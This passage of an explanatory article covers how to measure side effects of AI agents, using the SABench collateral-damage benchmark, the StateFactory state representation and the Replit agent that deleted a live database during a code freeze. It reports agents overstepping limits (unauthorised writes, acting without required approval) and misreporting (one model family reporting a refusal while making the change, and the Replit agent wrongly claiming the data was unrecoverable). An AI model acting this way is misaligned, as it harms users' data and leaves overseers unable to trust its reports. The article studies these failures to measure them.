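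The list of features still has to suit the request. A user who asks an agent to cancel a weekly budget review probably wants to cancel one meeting. But a calendar that stores the whole series as one row might record the cancellation of all future meetings as a single changed field, and need a new row with several fields to cancel just one. Counting changed fields would then rate cancelling the whole series as the smaller change, even though it affects people more.

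### When people disagree about the list

SABench tests how well agents keep to such lists in 201 tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. Its program doesn't compare databases. It extracts every successful write that the agent made, meaning every action that changed something, and subtracts the permitted ones:

collateral damage = writes made − (writes the user authorised ∪ bookkeeping writes)

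The only bookkeeping change that doesn't count as collateral damage is marking an email as read when the agent has also done something else with it, such as replying. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply but also commented on a linked internal ticket, and the comment counts as collateral damage.

Across all tasks and models, 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of successful runs caused collateral damage. The second figure is inflated by 45 tasks in which the request is deliberately ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, and the agent is supposed to ask before doing anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts every attempt as successful. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised write. The share of all runs that caused collateral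 damage ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models may do better.

Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 of the possible writes without seeing the program's verdicts. For 28 of them, no majority emerged for either "authorised" or "unauthorised". Of the other 78, the majority agreed with the program on 72. In the remaining six, the majority would have allowed a write that the program flagged, so the list seems to be slightly too strict. Everyone could see exactly what the agent would change, so the disagreement did not come from sensors or thresholds. The results also depend heavily on the choice of policy. The rate of collateral damage falls from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent if only writes visible to outsiders count.

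Telling the agent to ask for confirmation before any external write, or any write to something the user had not named, reduced collateral damage but made the agent less useful. On 115 of the riskier tasks, GPT-5.4's rate of collateral damage fell from 18.3 to 5.2 per cent, while the share of tasks in which it met the goal fell from 95.7 to 79.1 per cent. When told to list its intended writes first, it met the goal in 91.3 per cent of tasks, but the drop in collateral damage to 13.0 per cent could have been due to chance.

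### What exact values leave open

Exact records remove two of the difficulties with doors. The robot in the earlier example misread two of the 200 features in every check, but a program that reads a database makes almost none of these errors. Nobody has to decide how far a meeting must move before it counts as cancelled, either, because the developers of the calendar software already settled this by giving the status field a few fixed values.

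A live database has other users, however, so comparing copies from before and after the agent's run also picks up their changes. Benchmarks avoid this by giving each run its own copy of the database. SABench avoids it by recording only the agent's own actions, but this can miss changes that the software makes in response. For example, if an agent deletes a folder of a thousand files, the record may list only one deletion.

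Some effects occur outside the database. For example, deleting the record of a sent email doesn't make the people who read it forget it. Khurdi gives a subtler case, in which an agent must wait for an advisory board's approval before changing a company's systems. If the agent makes the change without approval, somebody can reset the database field afterwards, but the agent will still have acted without approval.

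Text fields again raise the problem of meaning, because the size of an edit doesn't show how much it changes what the text means. Suppose a support ticket contains the note "Do not refund before Friday." An agent that deletes the first two words reverses the instruction, while one that reformats a whole page may change hundreds of characters without changing the meaning. The assertions in Agent-Diff can test whether a text equals or contains a given phrase, but a test for whether it contains "cancelled" would accept both "the meeting is cancelled" and "the meeting is not cancelled".

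A measure of the distance between meanings might help. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* for a different purpose, measuring how close a language agent is to its goal. They explain that it is hard to find an abstract description of the world in which distances reflect progress. Earlier successes relied on vision models and low-level movement, but tasks described in language require more abstraction about both what things mean and how steps unfold over time.

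StateFactory uses a language model to turn text into objects with separate attributes. Its developers compared four levels of detail on tasks that included household chores, online shopping and stacking blocks. An error of 0 means predicted progress rises and falls exactly with real progress, and an error of about 0.71 means the two are unrelated.

| Description of the state | Error |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.57 |
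| Text with only the relevant information | 0.43 |
| Separate objects | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 |

Raw text contains too much irrelevant detail, and an important change affects only a small part of a long passage. Separating the objects helps, but a phrase such as "blue mug on the table" still combines colour with location, so if the mug moves, the unchanged colour obscures the change. Storing colour and location as separate attributes solves this.

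The measure also depends on how well a second model compares short texts. Shen and colleagues tested whether such models place a statement closer to a paraphrase than to a contradiction. One of the weaker models did so only 67 per cent of the time, and using it in StateFactory raised the error from 0.30 to 0.45. A measure of side effects would need the same ability to detect that the note about refunds now means the opposite.

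StateFactory would not detect side effects as it stands. It uses the goal to filter out irrelevant details, and its score is an average over the objects named in the goal:

progress = average over goal objects of (best match of identity × attributes)

An agent that cancelled the budget review and then deleted everything else on the calendar would get full marks. Planners that drop every feature the task does not need also miss such side effects.

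### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's AI coding agent. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to a Register article archived as the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025). The agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

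The evidence points to a disregarded instruction rather than a missing feature. Although an instruction about code does not obviously cover data, Lemkin later asked the agent about a "code and action freeze", in a question quoted by Tom's Hardware, and the directive to show all proposed changes would cover a deletion too. The loss of a whole database is also about as easy to detect as a change can be.

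A longer list of features would not have prevented the deletion. In Zhang and colleagues' method, locking a feature removes every plan that would change it. Lemkin's freeze was only text the agent read, and the agent still had the access to delete the data. A read-only account during the freeze would have worked more like a lock, and nobody would have had to decide which tables mattered.

The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. It also claimed that the data could not be recovered, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also restores databases. Such mistakes affect penalties based on lost options, which depend on what the agent believes it can undo. An agent that wrongly believed a backup existed would expect little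 penalty for deleting the original.

In Khurdi's tests, models from all six families tested went ahead at least once without the advisory board's approval on the task that required it, but none did so every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test would usually have missed the problem. One family of models made the change while reporting that it had refused, and the change was visible only in the database.

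*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) likewise never uses the agent's account as evidence. Its main measure counts only data still missing after a recovery attempt. The paper also records destructive commands that the database rejected and any write during a freeze, so it would register a case like Lemkin's even if a rollback restored every record.
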